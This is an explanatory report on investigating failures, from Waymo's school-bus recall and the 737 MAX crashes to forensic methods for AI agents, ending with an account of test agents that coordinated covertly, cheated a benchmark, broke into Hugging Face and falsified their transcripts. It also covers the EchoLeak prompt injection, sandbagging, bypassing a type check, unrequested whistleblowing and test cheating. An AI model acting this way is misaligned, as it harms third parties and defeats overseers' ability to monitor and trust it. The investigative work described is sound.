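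Waymo had designed its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. The August release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. The first known case was on 22 September. On 30 October, a company safety committee decided to send out a fix ahead of the normal schedule, and all affected cars had it by 17 November. Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. It reported 12 citations for the behaviour and no collisions.

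Waymo had a specific mechanism within six weeks of the first known case, and the release date matched when the problem began. But the explanation may not have covered every violation. Austin's school district told CBS News (2025) that Waymo had received its 20th citation of the school year there by 1 December, so at least eight citations either had another cause or had not yet been linked to the fault. In Atlanta, schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, according to Education Week (2026). Any that happened before the August release would need a different explanation.

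Waymo believed its changes had made the cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Austin's school district disagreed and complained of five violations after Waymo wrote to it on 5 November, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Those five are weak evidence against the repair, because installation began only that day and some of the cars may still have had the old software. Later violations are stronger evidence. The district's total had reached 24 by mid-January 2026, School Transportation News reported, and the NTSB is examining another violation from 25 March, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* (2026).

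One of the January cases shows how a failure can recur even if the original diagnosis was right. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then asked a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

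According to this preliminary account, the car stopped correctly and then acted on a wrong answer from a person. Nothing in the account suggests that it moved because it calculated that it was blocking the bus. The November correction could have worked perfectly and still not prevented this violation. Five weeks earlier, NHTSA had asked Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) how remote assistants decide whether a car may pass a stopped bus. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

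On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query, which examines whether a recall solved the problem. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, and NHTSA will also use it to look for the causes of the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" to how its cars behave around school buses and had "received no citations since March", in a statement quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). The query could lead NHTSA to demand a new or wider recall, or to close the case without one. Opening it does not mean that NHTSA has found that the repair failed.

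Most incidents came after the repair, but this is weaker evidence against the repair than it seems, because the period after it was about four times as long. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks, while schools had been open for roughly 35 weeks between the repair and November 2026. Violations could have become 70 per cent less frequent, and there would still have been 12 after the repair for every ten before it (10 × 4 × 0.3). To calculate the real rate, an outsider would need to know how often the cars met a stopped school bus. NHTSA asked Waymo for that number in December 2025, but its public filing on the query marks even the total count of incidents as confidential, as Bot Mutiny reported.

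Waymo's reply, if accurate, is stronger evidence of improvement. The 12 citations in its recall report came within about seven weeks. At that rate, the roughly 20 weeks of school between the end of March and early November would have brought more than 30, so chance is a poor explanation for there being none. But a citation depends on someone recording the violation and issuing a ticket, and the first known case in September 2025 didn't lead to one. Even a real improvement wouldn't confirm the original diagnosis, because the November software contained other changes to behaviour around school buses. If the violations stopped only in March, something Waymo did after November may have stopped them.

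### The Boeing 737 MAX

Waymo reported no collisions with its recall, but a repeated failure can be fatal. In October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia. On 10 March 2019, another MAX, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. Indonesia was still investigating the first crash and did not publish its final report until October 2019.

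In both accidents, faulty readings from one sensor activated a system called MCAS (ThisDay, 2022). MCAS is software that automatically pushes the nose down, and it relied on a single sensor to measure the angle of attack, which is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. On the Ethiopian flight, MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the aircraft hit the ground.

Soon after the first crash, Boeing issued a bulletin to operators and the US aviation regulator issued an emergency directive. Both came four months before the second crash, according to an NTSB comment quoted by AAA (2023). They told crews how to respond if the aircraft's nose moved down without a command. A faster final report might therefore have made little difference, because the most important fact was already available. The delay in removing the danger did more harm. Airlines kept flying the aircraft with MCAS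 still dependent on one sensor, and relied on pilots to recognise the problem and respond correctly.

Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau published its final report on 23 December 2022, more than 45 months after the crash. It concluded that electrical faults dating from the aircraft's production had made the sensor's heater fail, which led to the false readings (AIN, 2023). The NTSB, which took part in the investigation, disagreed. It found that an object, most likely a bird, had struck the sensor and broken off its vane, the small external fin that aligns with the airflow. NTSB investigators had given Ethiopia evidence that the final report left out.

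A bird strike and an electrical fault would each explain the bad readings, so the dispute depends on which one the physical evidence rules out. The public evidence better supports a bird strike. The NTSB relied on tests by Collins Aerospace, according to Fear of Landing's *Controversy Surrounds Final Report on Ethiopian flight 302*. It also objected that Ethiopia's report gave no details to support an electrical fault, according to Claims Journal's *US Board Says Boeing Max Likely Hit a Bird Before 2019 Crash* (2023).

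The other disagreement was about the crew. The NTSB agreed that MCAS's inputs belonged in the probable cause, but wanted to add how the pilots had handled the aircraft's trim and thrust, according to AVweb's *NTSB Challenges Ethiopian Aviation Authority On Max Crash Final Report*. The NTSB also blamed the airline for not preparing its crews. France's air accident investigation agency, the BEA, also thought the report paid too little attention to the crew's performance, especially before MCAS activated.

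Boeing is an American company and Ethiopian Airlines belongs to the Ethiopian state, so both governments had an interest in the outcome. French investigators had no obvious reason to protect Boeing, whose main rival, Airbus, is based in France. Their agreement with the NTSB makes the criticism of the crew more credible, but it does not make the pilots' actions more important than the design that put them in that position.

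Annex 13 gives countries that take part in an investigation the right to have their comments appended to the final report. Ethiopia did not include the NTSB's comments, so the NTSB took the unusual step of publishing them itself. Ethiopia's report contained only a link to an outdated version, according to Key.Aero. Anyone who read only the official report would not have known how strongly two experienced agencies disagreed with it.

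### Judging earlier decisions with hindsight

People who know how events turned out tend to overestimate how predictable they were. This hindsight bias makes judgements about past decisions unreliable, including the judgement that airlines should have stopped flying the MAX after the first crash, which seems obvious after the second. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of a nineteenth-century war between British and Gurkha forces. He told some of them that a particular outcome had occurred, and they rated it as more likely than people who weren't told an outcome did, even when what he told them was false.

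Investigators are prone to hindsight bias because they work backwards from the accident. They notice the warning that came before it but can easily overlook dozens of similar warnings that no accident followed. Relying on records made before the failure helps. Before the Tempe crash, Uber knew that operators were breaking its phone rule, so the NTSB could conclude without hindsight that the company should have expected distraction.

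It also helps to compare the failure with runs where nothing went wrong. If the retailer's agent wrote "this looks like the test data" before deleting the wrong database, an investigator should check how often it wrote the same thing and was right. If the phrase appears in every successful run too, it can't by itself explain the failure.

### The dispute over root causes

An investigator can nearly always trace a failure one step further back. Waymo's cars passed school buses because the cars calculated that they were in the way, and they made that calculation because engineers had changed the cars' predictions. The engineers released the change because their tests had not caught the problem, and the tests may have missed it because nobody had thought to combine a waiting car with a school bus. The recall report goes back only as far as the change in the predictions, but NHTSA also asked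 how Waymo monitors its cars around school buses and how it designs the system its remote assistants use.

Where an investigator stops depends partly on the evidence and partly on what the investigator can change. Waymo can correct its software, and a regulator can demand a recall. A safety board can address recommendations to almost anyone, so it has more reason to examine training, management and oversight. Stopping is reasonable if there is no good evidence for the next cause in the chain, or if nobody could act on it, but it is harder to defend if that cause leads back to the investigating organisation.

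Researchers in systems safety, who study how whole organisations and technologies produce accidents, object to the phrase "root cause". Richard Cook, a physician who studied accidents, argued in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998) that complex systems always contain many hidden flaws, and that disasters happen only when several of them combine. In his view, naming one root cause satisfies a social need for blame and misrepresents how the failure happened. The engineer Nancy Leveson, in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), adds that accidents can arise from interactions between parts that all work as designed. The crew of the Vincennes, for example, shot down an airliner even though the ship's Aegis system worked as designed.

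The second MAX crash supports this objection. A working sensor, a second sensor that MCAS checked before acting, better-prepared pilots, or a decision to ground the aircraft might each have prevented it. Calling the lack of any one of these the root cause encourages readers to neglect the others.

Engineers can't fix everything at once, and a good candidate to fix first is a condition that many routes to the harm share. If MCAS had not depended on one sensor, a bird strike and an electrical fault would both have been much less dangerous, so Boeing did not need to know which had happened before it changed the design. Waymo's correction in November 2025 blocked only one route to a violation, and a remote assistant's wrong answer provided another. An investigator can call an early condition "a root cause" if the report also names the other conditions and explains why this one should be fixed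 first.

Companies can also reduce the danger before they know the cause. In a separate recall in June 2026, Waymo (2026) told NHTSA that it had restricted freeway driving "until the root causes could be identified and appropriately addressed". Austin's school district had demanded a similar precaution in November 2025. It wanted Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the company could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo disagreed with the pause, which would have covered many of its busiest hours. The pause would also have kept the car off the road at 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, when the remote assistant in Michigan gave the wrong answer.

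## How is an AI agent's behaviour explained after the fact?

Unlike crash investigators, people investigating an AI agent can sometimes restart it just before the harmful act, change one thing and see whether it behaves differently. But they need records that often no longer exist. With those records, their methods are fairly good at finding which features of a situation influenced the agent, but much less good at establishing whether it knew it was acting against its user's wishes. Software that reads an agent's logs to identify the faulty step is improving quickly, but a leading tool still picks the wrong step in nearly half the failures in a standard test.

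### What EchoLeak leaves undecided

Ezell and colleagues identify the records needed to investigate each type of cause. For system factors, such as training data or the developer's standing instructions to the model, investigators need the system's documentation, its change logs and sometimes access to the model itself. For contextual factors, they need the user's request, the material the agent read, and information about the agent's tools and what they could do. Cognitive errors show up mainly in the activity log, which records the model's written reasoning and actions.

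Their main example is EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that can read its user's email. In 2025, the security group Aim Labs found that an attacker could send an email with hidden instructions and make Copilot reveal confidential data, without the user doing anything. This kind of attack is called an indirect prompt injection. Microsoft fixed the weakness after the researchers reported it, but public information still leaves a question open for each type of cause:

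| Type of cause | What is public | What is undecided | Records that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Copilot's software did not filter out the instructions or stop the data from leaving | How its defences worked and why they failed | Documentation and change logs for the defences and the repair |
| Contextual | The attacker's request was in an inbox that Copilot could read | Which wordings would have worked | The email and the prompts that Copilot's software built from it |
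| Cognitive | Copilot followed the hidden instructions | Whether it mistook them for the user's, or recognised them and complied anyway | The model's written reasoning |

The two cognitive explanations need different fixes. If the model couldn't distinguish the email's text from its user's request, marking outside text more clearly might be enough. If it identified the instructions as an outsider's and still followed them, it would need training in whose instructions to follow. Without the records, outsiders also can't judge whether Microsoft removed the underlying weakness or blocked only one way it could cause a failure, as Waymo's first school bus correction did.

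### What a replay needs

To rerun a failure, investigators need the exact model version and its settings, everything the model received as input, the state of the files it worked on, and the responses from its tools. At the retailer, that would include a copy of the server as it stood on Friday evening, with the misnamed database still on it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post by researchers who study suspicious behaviour in AI models, lists the message history and snapshots of the file system as the minimum.

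Even these may not be enough if the agent used live services, since nobody can safely repeat a payment, for example, to see what the bank's system returns. The post suggests simulating the missing responses with a language model. That would let the run continue, but any difference in behaviour might then come from the simulation.

The developer may also have deleted its records. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers "zero data retention", under which they normally stored nothing. If nobody noticed a failure for three months, the developer's copy would be gone under either the 30-day default or zero data retention, and investigators would depend on whatever the customer had kept. Ezell and colleagues recommend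 longer storage where failures are more likely or more serious, for example when agents help people make financial decisions.

A saved state can look complete and still replay incorrectly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) showed this in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*. They took snapshots of 24 states in a test environment where tools sometimes failed at random, and continued each one with a fixed script instead of a model. A digital fingerprint confirmed that the copies were identical, but the replays departed from the original run in nine of the 24 states when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20 per cent of the time. The snapshots had left out the computer's position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which calls would fail. Restoring that position removed every difference.

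Five copies of each snapshot always agreed with one another, so a team that compared only its own replays would have missed the differences from the original record. Investigators therefore need to check an unedited replay against that record before changing anything. But the differences never affected the task's final result, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure whether they would change a real model's behaviour.

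### Reading the chain of thought

Investigators usually begin by reading the model's reasoning in many runs, including successful ones, and listing the explanations it suggests. The reasoning can show that the model interpreted its situation in a way that would be hard to guess from its actions. In one test, the model DeepSeek R1 deliberately did badly on maths problems after reading documentation about what would happen if it scored too well. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports that R1 had often taken the documentation as an instruction to underperform, although its behaviour looked like an attempt to avoid the consequences.

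A model's stated reasons can also point to the wrong cause. In *Why did my model do that?*, Aditya and Gerson asked Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 model to improve an email seeking investment in a company. A legal review in the company's files revealed that its main client was using the product to monitor ethnic minorities in Myanmar. In 65 per cent of runs, the model blew the whistle by adding its concerns to the email. It justified its actions with many reasons at once. Removing the ethical content from the files reduced whistleblowing more than any other single change. Ethics was not the reason the model gave most often, so an investigator who ranked the reasons by how often they appeared would have got the order wrong.

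An agent's written reasoning may also get plain facts wrong. Anthropic reported a real incident in which Claude repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. Training can make the problem worse. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which developers penalised models for reasoning about cheating, and the models learned to hide the bad behaviour. A chain of thought that shows no misconduct is therefore weak evidence that none occurred, especially if the developer has trained the model on what its reasoning should look like.

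### Questioning the model

An investigator can stop a transcript at a chosen point and add a question, such as whether the last action was allowed. The model then answers as the agent, still in the middle of its task. The investigator can also show the same transcript to a fresh copy of the model, present it as somebody else's work, and ask about it.

The two approaches can give opposite answers. In one experiment described in a reader's comment on *Why did my model do that?*, Kimi K2 Thinking, another Moonshot model, had read a file containing a secret number. When questioned as the agent, it called this legitimate 80 per cent of the time, but it never did so when asked about it in the third person. The third-person answers suggest that the model could recognise the rule, but they do not show that it was taking the rule into account when it opened the file. It may have produced its justification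 only when asked.

Asking a model what it would do is no more reliable. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) compared models' answers to hypothetical dilemmas with what they did on programming tasks that tempted them to cheat. Across 21 combinations of model and level of pressure, stated willingness to cheat was almost unrelated to actual cheating, with a rank correlation of 0.08, where 1 is perfect agreement. Gemini 3.6 Flash chose a shortcut in only two of 200 dilemmas but cheated in all 120 of its programming episodes.

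A model can also learn to deny what it does. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as secret political loyalties. The models don't admit to these behaviours when asked directly because the researchers trained them not to, so the study doesn't show how common such denials are in ordinary models. Still, an investigator shouldn't treat a model's denial as evidence until other tests support it.

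### Resampling edited transcripts

Resampling gives more direct evidence because it measures what the model does. The investigator reruns the model from the original transcript and from a copy with one detail changed, then compares how often the behaviour appears. If the transcript is long, restarting from different points can first show which part to examine. For example, if the retailer's agent rarely deletes the database when restarted before it lists the databases, but nearly always does when restarted just afterwards, something in that list probably influences the deletion.

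Investigators can make the same kind of change to the instructions or files at the start of a task. In the investment test, Aditya and Gerson replaced the surveillance material with mundane content, and whistleblowing fell from 65 per cent to zero, so the surveillance was the trigger. Removing only the ethical content left the rate at 35 per cent, and it fell to about 3 per cent only when they removed several factors together.

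Changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden had no effect on its own, but once the researchers had removed several other motives, the same change reduced whistleblowing from 18 to 13 per cent. Small effects like this take many runs to confirm. By a standard statistical calculation, an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 65 to 35 per cent requires about 40 runs of each version, while the same chance of detecting a fall from 18 to 13 per cent requires more than 800.

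An edit may also remove only part of what it was meant to remove, or change something else by accident. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe a further problem that arises when the edited history no longer matches the world. Suppose investigators rewrite the retailer's transcript so that the agent never deleted anything, but leave the database missing from the server. The agent would then face a situation that could never have occurred, and investigators would learn little about the real failure from its behaviour. To measure the full effect of the deletion, investigators would have to restart from before it happened.

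Even a well-designed edit may explain only part of the behaviour. In another experiment, DeepSeek R1 deceived its users in 46.9 per cent of runs, and the researchers suspected that it was trying to stay consistent with what it had apparently done before. According to the same comment on *Why did my model do that?*, resampling its reasoning without the sentences about its identity reduced the rate only to 33 per cent.

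### Looking inside the model

Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Researchers can sometimes identify patterns in them that correspond to a concept or a behaviour. OpenAI describes a method that starts with several continuations of the same text, some of which show a given behaviour and some of which don't. Researchers calculate which internal features contributed more to the continuations that show it. They then strengthen or weaken those features, which is called steering, and check whether new continuations change.

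The comparison needs continuations that share a starting point, and agent runs seldom include them. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) examined agents that tried to use parts of a web page that did not exist. The valid and invalid actions could come from different pages, tasks and points in a run, so clean comparisons were rarely possible. The researchers also trained a probe, a simple program that predicts behaviour from activations. It could predict the invalid actions, but it stopped working when they changed only the format in which the agent wrote its actions, so it had probably learned something about the format as well as the mistake. The internal features that best separated valid from invalid actions were linked to words unrelated to the behaviour.

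The method can sometimes trace a behaviour to its origin in training, which is an important advantage. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* studied an open model that had started to comply with harmful requests it used to refuse. The company used probes to find the training examples responsible, removed them and retrained the model, which significantly reduced the behaviour. This comes close to demonstrating a root cause, but the test requires the training data and the means to retrain the model, and usually only the developer of a commercial model has both.

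### Misalignment or mistake?

Suppose an AI company's coding agent deletes the program that monitors it. A filter that asks a person to approve destructive commands might prevent a repeat if the agent was confused, but an agent that meant to escape monitoring might find a way around the filter. Model forensics is the use of experiments and records to establish why a model took a particular action. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* classifies a harmful action as misalignment if the system knowingly violated the user's intent, and as a mistake if the system caused the harm without realising it.

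The post lists ten cases in which alarming behaviour turned out to have a less sinister explanation. The cases were chosen to make that point, so they can't be used to estimate how often such explanations are right. They still show why an investigator shouldn't infer intent from the action alone.

*Model Incrimination*, a paper listed for a 2026 machine-learning conference, describes six settings for practising such investigations. In each, the researchers read the chain of thought for possible explanations, then tested them, mainly by changing the environment. They never had a confirmed answer to compare with, so they relied on agreement between independent experiments.

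In one case, Kimi K2 Thinking had the small programming job of adding an automatic check for type errors (places where a program uses the wrong kind of data) and then saving its changes. The program already contained many such errors, so the new check blocked the save. The model could either fix them all or bypass the check, against its instructions. It bypassed the check in 13 per cent of runs. Its reasoning included remarks such as "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work".

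The researchers worked out what each explanation would predict:

| Possible explanation | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model avoids effort | It will use workarounds less often when there are fewer errors to fix | The rate fell smoothly as the number of errors fell |
| It wrongly thinks it should leave the errors alone | Asked in the third person, it will sometimes advise leaving them | It never did |
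| It knows the developer would object | After a workaround, it will more often choose a narrow review that would miss what it did | It did not |

They concluded that the laziness was real but that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment. They also acknowledged that they could easily be wrong. The evidence for laziness is fairly strong because the rate changed with the amount of work, and the third-person answers make a simple misunderstanding less likely.

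The test for a cover-up is weaker. The model might have suspected it was being tested, misunderstood the choice of review, or been willing to take a shortcut but not to hide it. A model can also break a rule knowingly and openly. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, a later model, Kimi K3, cheated in 83 of 120 episodes, but in 70 of those it explained the problem clearly and asked the team to correct the faulty test. By the post's definition, knowingly breaking an instruction is misalignment even if the model admits it. The absence of a cover-up therefore doesn't show whether Kimi K2 Thinking knew that its user would object.

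### Can behaviour reveal a motive?

Repeated tests can eliminate some of the possible motives for an agent's action, because motives that lead to the same action in one situation often predict different actions in others. Critics can still object that no amount of behaviour proves a motive, since different motives can produce the same action. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* accepts this and calls it the core difficulty of its field.

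For example, Aditya and Gerson kept the content of the investment email the same and changed its recipient. Kimi K2.5 disclosed the surveillance in 88 per cent of runs when the recipient was the company's board, but in 29 per cent for a reporter, 23 per cent for a regulator and 11 per cent for landlords. The recipient's financial stake in the company seems to have mattered, which would have been hard to guess from the model's talk of human rights. If the main motive had been public accountability, the model should have disclosed most often to the reporter and the regulator, and a purely ethical motive would have produced more even rates.

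However, a model that recognised such tests could behave well in all of them. A model may also have no single motive, since one part of it might drive an action while another represents disapproval of that action. The post therefore defines a motive modestly, as a simple factor that helps explain a model's behaviour across many situations. That definition would be enough for the retailer, which mainly needs to know when its agent is likely to delete another database, but it is a weaker basis for claiming that a model intended harm.

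### Can software find the faulty step?

This work takes time, so researchers are trying to automate part of it. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, created a test called Who&When from 184 failures by teams of AI agents. The software being tested reads the log and identifies the agent responsible and the decisive step, defined as the earliest step that, if corrected, would have made the task succeed. Three experts needed 84 hours to label the failures, or about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their first answers. The best automated method in 2025 identified the right agent 53.5 per cent of the time and the right step 14.2 per cent of the time.

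By October 2026, the best results were much higher. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) correctly identified the agent at fault in 72.3 per cent of cases and the step in 52.7 per cent. The software maps which steps used information from earlier ones and traces errors back to their source. In one failure, a team of agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. One agent retrieved the correct table at step 12, another overlooked the film *Demon Slayer* in it at step 16, and the wrong total appeared at step 19. DeFA correctly identified step 16 as the source of the error. Some of the progress comes from better models, since one of the simple methods from 2025 reached 37.5 per cent when Deng and colleagues ran it on a newer model.

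Scores are higher still on a larger test, Who&When Pro. Its creators inserted one error into each of a set of successful runs and kept the 12,326 that then failed, so they know which step caused each failure (*ReCast*, 2026). On 300 of these runs, DeFA found the right step 80.3 per cent of the time, but named the right kind of mistake in only 41 per cent. An inserted error may be easier to spot than a natural one. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that cues in the test let a simple program match or beat the older model GPT-4.1 without checking any step against the others. A high score on Who&When Pro is therefore weaker evidence of skill than it looks.

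Testing whether acting on a diagnosis fixes the failure is more informative than comparing the diagnosis with a label. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested 13 models on 62 failures in the simulated back office of an online shop. Each model read a failed run, chose one step and proposed a replacement action. The researchers then restored the shop to its state before that step, made the replacement and let the original agent continue. They did this five times. They also replayed the agent's own action five times, because agents sometimes succeed on a second attempt without help. The score is the success rate with the replacement minus the success rate with the original action.

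On one failed refund task, several models proposed a better email to the customer. The agent then succeeded in all five attempts, compared with one in five after its original email, so the correction scored 80 points. Another model wrongly placed the error one step earlier and changed a refund there. This made the outcome worse and scored minus 60, because the agent failed every time after the change but succeeded three times in five without it.

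Grok 4.7 had the highest average score, 51.3 points, but none of the differences between the 13 models was statistically reliable. There were five failures that no model repaired. Canale and Soulis caution that a repair can succeed without correcting the earliest cause. Replacing the retailer's deletion command with a request for approval would have saved the database, but the agent would still have misread the instruction.

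## What did outsiders learn about the Hugging Face attack?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability found a way to message one another, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then gave access to two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and to the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Researchers who test fault-finding software can give it a complete log of each failure, but these three investigators had no complete log and had to work out how much of it was missing. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) on 26 August, four weeks after agreeing terms with OpenAI. They established most of what the agents did and many of the reasons the agents wrote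 down. The agreement did not let them investigate how training had produced the behaviour.

### What happened in July

The agents were working on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym. Each task gives the agent a program and a weakness in it, which the agent must use to obtain a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 95 per cent of those later involved in the attack ran on an unreleased research model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with some of its safeguards switched off for the test.

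An estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs were impossible to break into in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and on 8 July some began leaving messages on a server that OpenAI provided for installing software. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had used the server to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained improperly. OpenAI had not included that check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags. Instead, they spent days on projects to deceive the scorer. In one minor project, agents searched the internet for clues about how the scorer worked, which led some of them to Hugging Face. On 11 July, one of them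 got Hugging Face's servers to disclose private data. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents then established on the board soon joined the attack.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the processes that handle datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. Three days later it made its first public statement, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which said the company still did not know which model was responsible.

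OpenAI discovered on 20 July, nine days after the agents' first break-in, that its own test was the source of the attack. While investigating an alert about OpenAI's systems, its staff found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them, and said that its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server.

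### Three visits

The outside investigation began on the evening of 29 July and was supposed to last two days. OpenAI invited the three researchers back twice, and their account of the incident changed each time.

| Visit | Transcripts | What became clearer |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | The number of agents and the existence of a busy message board |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | The kinds of message, the approximate time of each action, and how agents reasoned about ethics |
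| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | The large joint projects, the agents that led them, and the falsified transcripts |

On the first visit, the researchers also received about 150,000 entries from the message board. Late on the last day, they received a full copy, which had about 1.2 million entries. Most entries were fragments because agents had to split a file into hundreds or thousands of pieces to post it. The researchers interviewed nine OpenAI employees over the three visits and used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

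The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but not the time of each action. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct these in the time available, so the researchers did it themselves. They looked for moments when an agent happened to see the current time, such as in a reply from a website, and estimated the times in between. To test the method, they hid about 139,000 known times and estimated each from its neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds, but the worst estimate was about nine hours off. The timeline can therefore show which project came first, but not always which of two agents acted first.

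Some of the most important findings came only with the last set of transcripts. The researchers learned that PHASEONE, a word that appeared often on the board, was part of the names of two agents. They had thought it was a stage in some project. One of the two agents had started the board, and the other had become its busiest organiser, sending about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Ajeya Cotra, one of the two METR investigators, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that before the third visit they had not known whether the agents' orders to "hold" or "veto" an action had any effect or were play-acting. With nearly all the transcripts, they could follow an order from the agent that wrote it to the agents that carried it out.

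Outsiders could then see that agents sometimes risked their own tasks to help the others. An organiser would recruit agents for experiments that might end their runs, choosing those that had little computing budget left or no longer expected to pass. Several crashed or disabled themselves, and the rest learned from the result. A researcher who had only a crashed agent's transcript might reasonably have blamed the crash on incompetence.

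### How much of the record was missing?

On the second visit, the researchers found a way to estimate how much of the activity their transcripts covered. An agent had written each message on the board, so a complete set of transcripts should have shown where it did so. The researchers could therefore pick messages at random and measure the share they could trace to a transcript.

The outside investigators picked 100 messages, of which 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and could trace only three of those 15 to their authors. That is 20 per cent, but with such a small sample, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 7 to 45 per cent. Even the top of that range is below half, so they warned OpenAI in their draft that they were probably missing most of the activity related to the attack.

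The interval accounts for chance in which messages were sampled, but not for mistakes in searching the transcripts. When OpenAI searched the same transcripts more carefully, it found six of the 15 authors. With six, the interval runs from about 20 to 64 per cent, so the sample no longer rules out the possibility that the transcripts covered more than half of the activity. The warning was correct, although the evidence for it was weaker than it first seemed.

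OpenAI settled the matter with a larger sample of 2,000 random messages. It narrowed these to about 300 that were clearly about the attack and traced 25 per cent of them. Because this search would also have missed some authors, the company estimated that the true coverage was roughly 30 per cent.

| Check | Messages | Traced to an author | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside researchers, second visit | 15 about the attack | 3 (20%) | 7–45% |
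| OpenAI's repeat search | The same 15 | 6 (40%) | 20–64% |
| OpenAI's larger sample | About 300 about the attack | About 75 (25%) | 20–30% |
| Outside researchers, third visit | 100 on any subject | 99 (99%) | 95–100% |

This check led to the broader dataset. On 3 August, the researchers had let OpenAI choose between providing more data and publishing sooner with the gaps clearly stated. OpenAI chose to publish sooner because collecting everything would have taken much longer. On 12 August, it sent the result from its larger sample and invited the researchers back to examine a more complete set.

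The new transcripts were also selected more fairly. OpenAI had chosen the earlier ones by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face or the weaknesses the agents had exploited. That method would tend to leave out agents that worked only on the board's other projects, making the attack look more central than it was. For the third visit, OpenAI searched for every ExploitGym run that mentioned the message board, and found 1,074 from the research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol.

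In the final check, the researchers traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that posted them, and another six to an agent in the dataset but not to a particular action. The dataset therefore included nearly all the agents that posted, and the researchers concluded that these agents produced well over 95 per cent of the board's activity. But many transcripts were incomplete, because they ended early or lost a stretch when a test machine reset, so the researchers estimated that they could read a bit over 90 per cent of the activity.

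These percentages are shares of messages. Cotra told Patel that the earlier set contained roughly 30 per cent of the agents on the board, but the check did not measure the share of agents. An agent that posted a thousand messages was far more likely to appear in the sample than one that posted twice, and an agent that only read the board could not appear.

The percentages also cover only one message board during one week. OpenAI estimated that this board carried at least 95 per cent of the unsanctioned messages that agents sent through its software server. Some agents also exchanged files on outside services, including Hugging Face, but the researchers thought these channels carried a small minority of the relevant messages.

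### Transcripts that the agents had falsified

A nearly complete set of transcripts can be misleading if agents have changed what the transcripts record. The researchers found that in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7 per cent, an agent had made the record of an action differ from what happened. All the cases they found were small trials and easy to spot.

The agents wrote that they were falsifying actions to fool the automated scorer, and the researchers found none that stated an aim of deceiving people. They also found no agent that tried to disguise its chain of thought, so a reader could often find the plan to falsify an action in the same transcript as the false entry. An agent that wanted to fool a human investigator would have had reason to hide the plan too.

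The true share is probably higher than 7 per cent. The AI-run search that found the 96 transcripts missed several cases that the researchers had found by other means, and it could not have found a falsification that left no trace. The researchers thought it unlikely that any agent had managed this, because they would then have expected to see some moderately good attempts too. Agents also often tried to delete or rewrite earlier parts of their transcripts. The researchers saw no sign that any had succeeded by 13 July, but could not rule it out.

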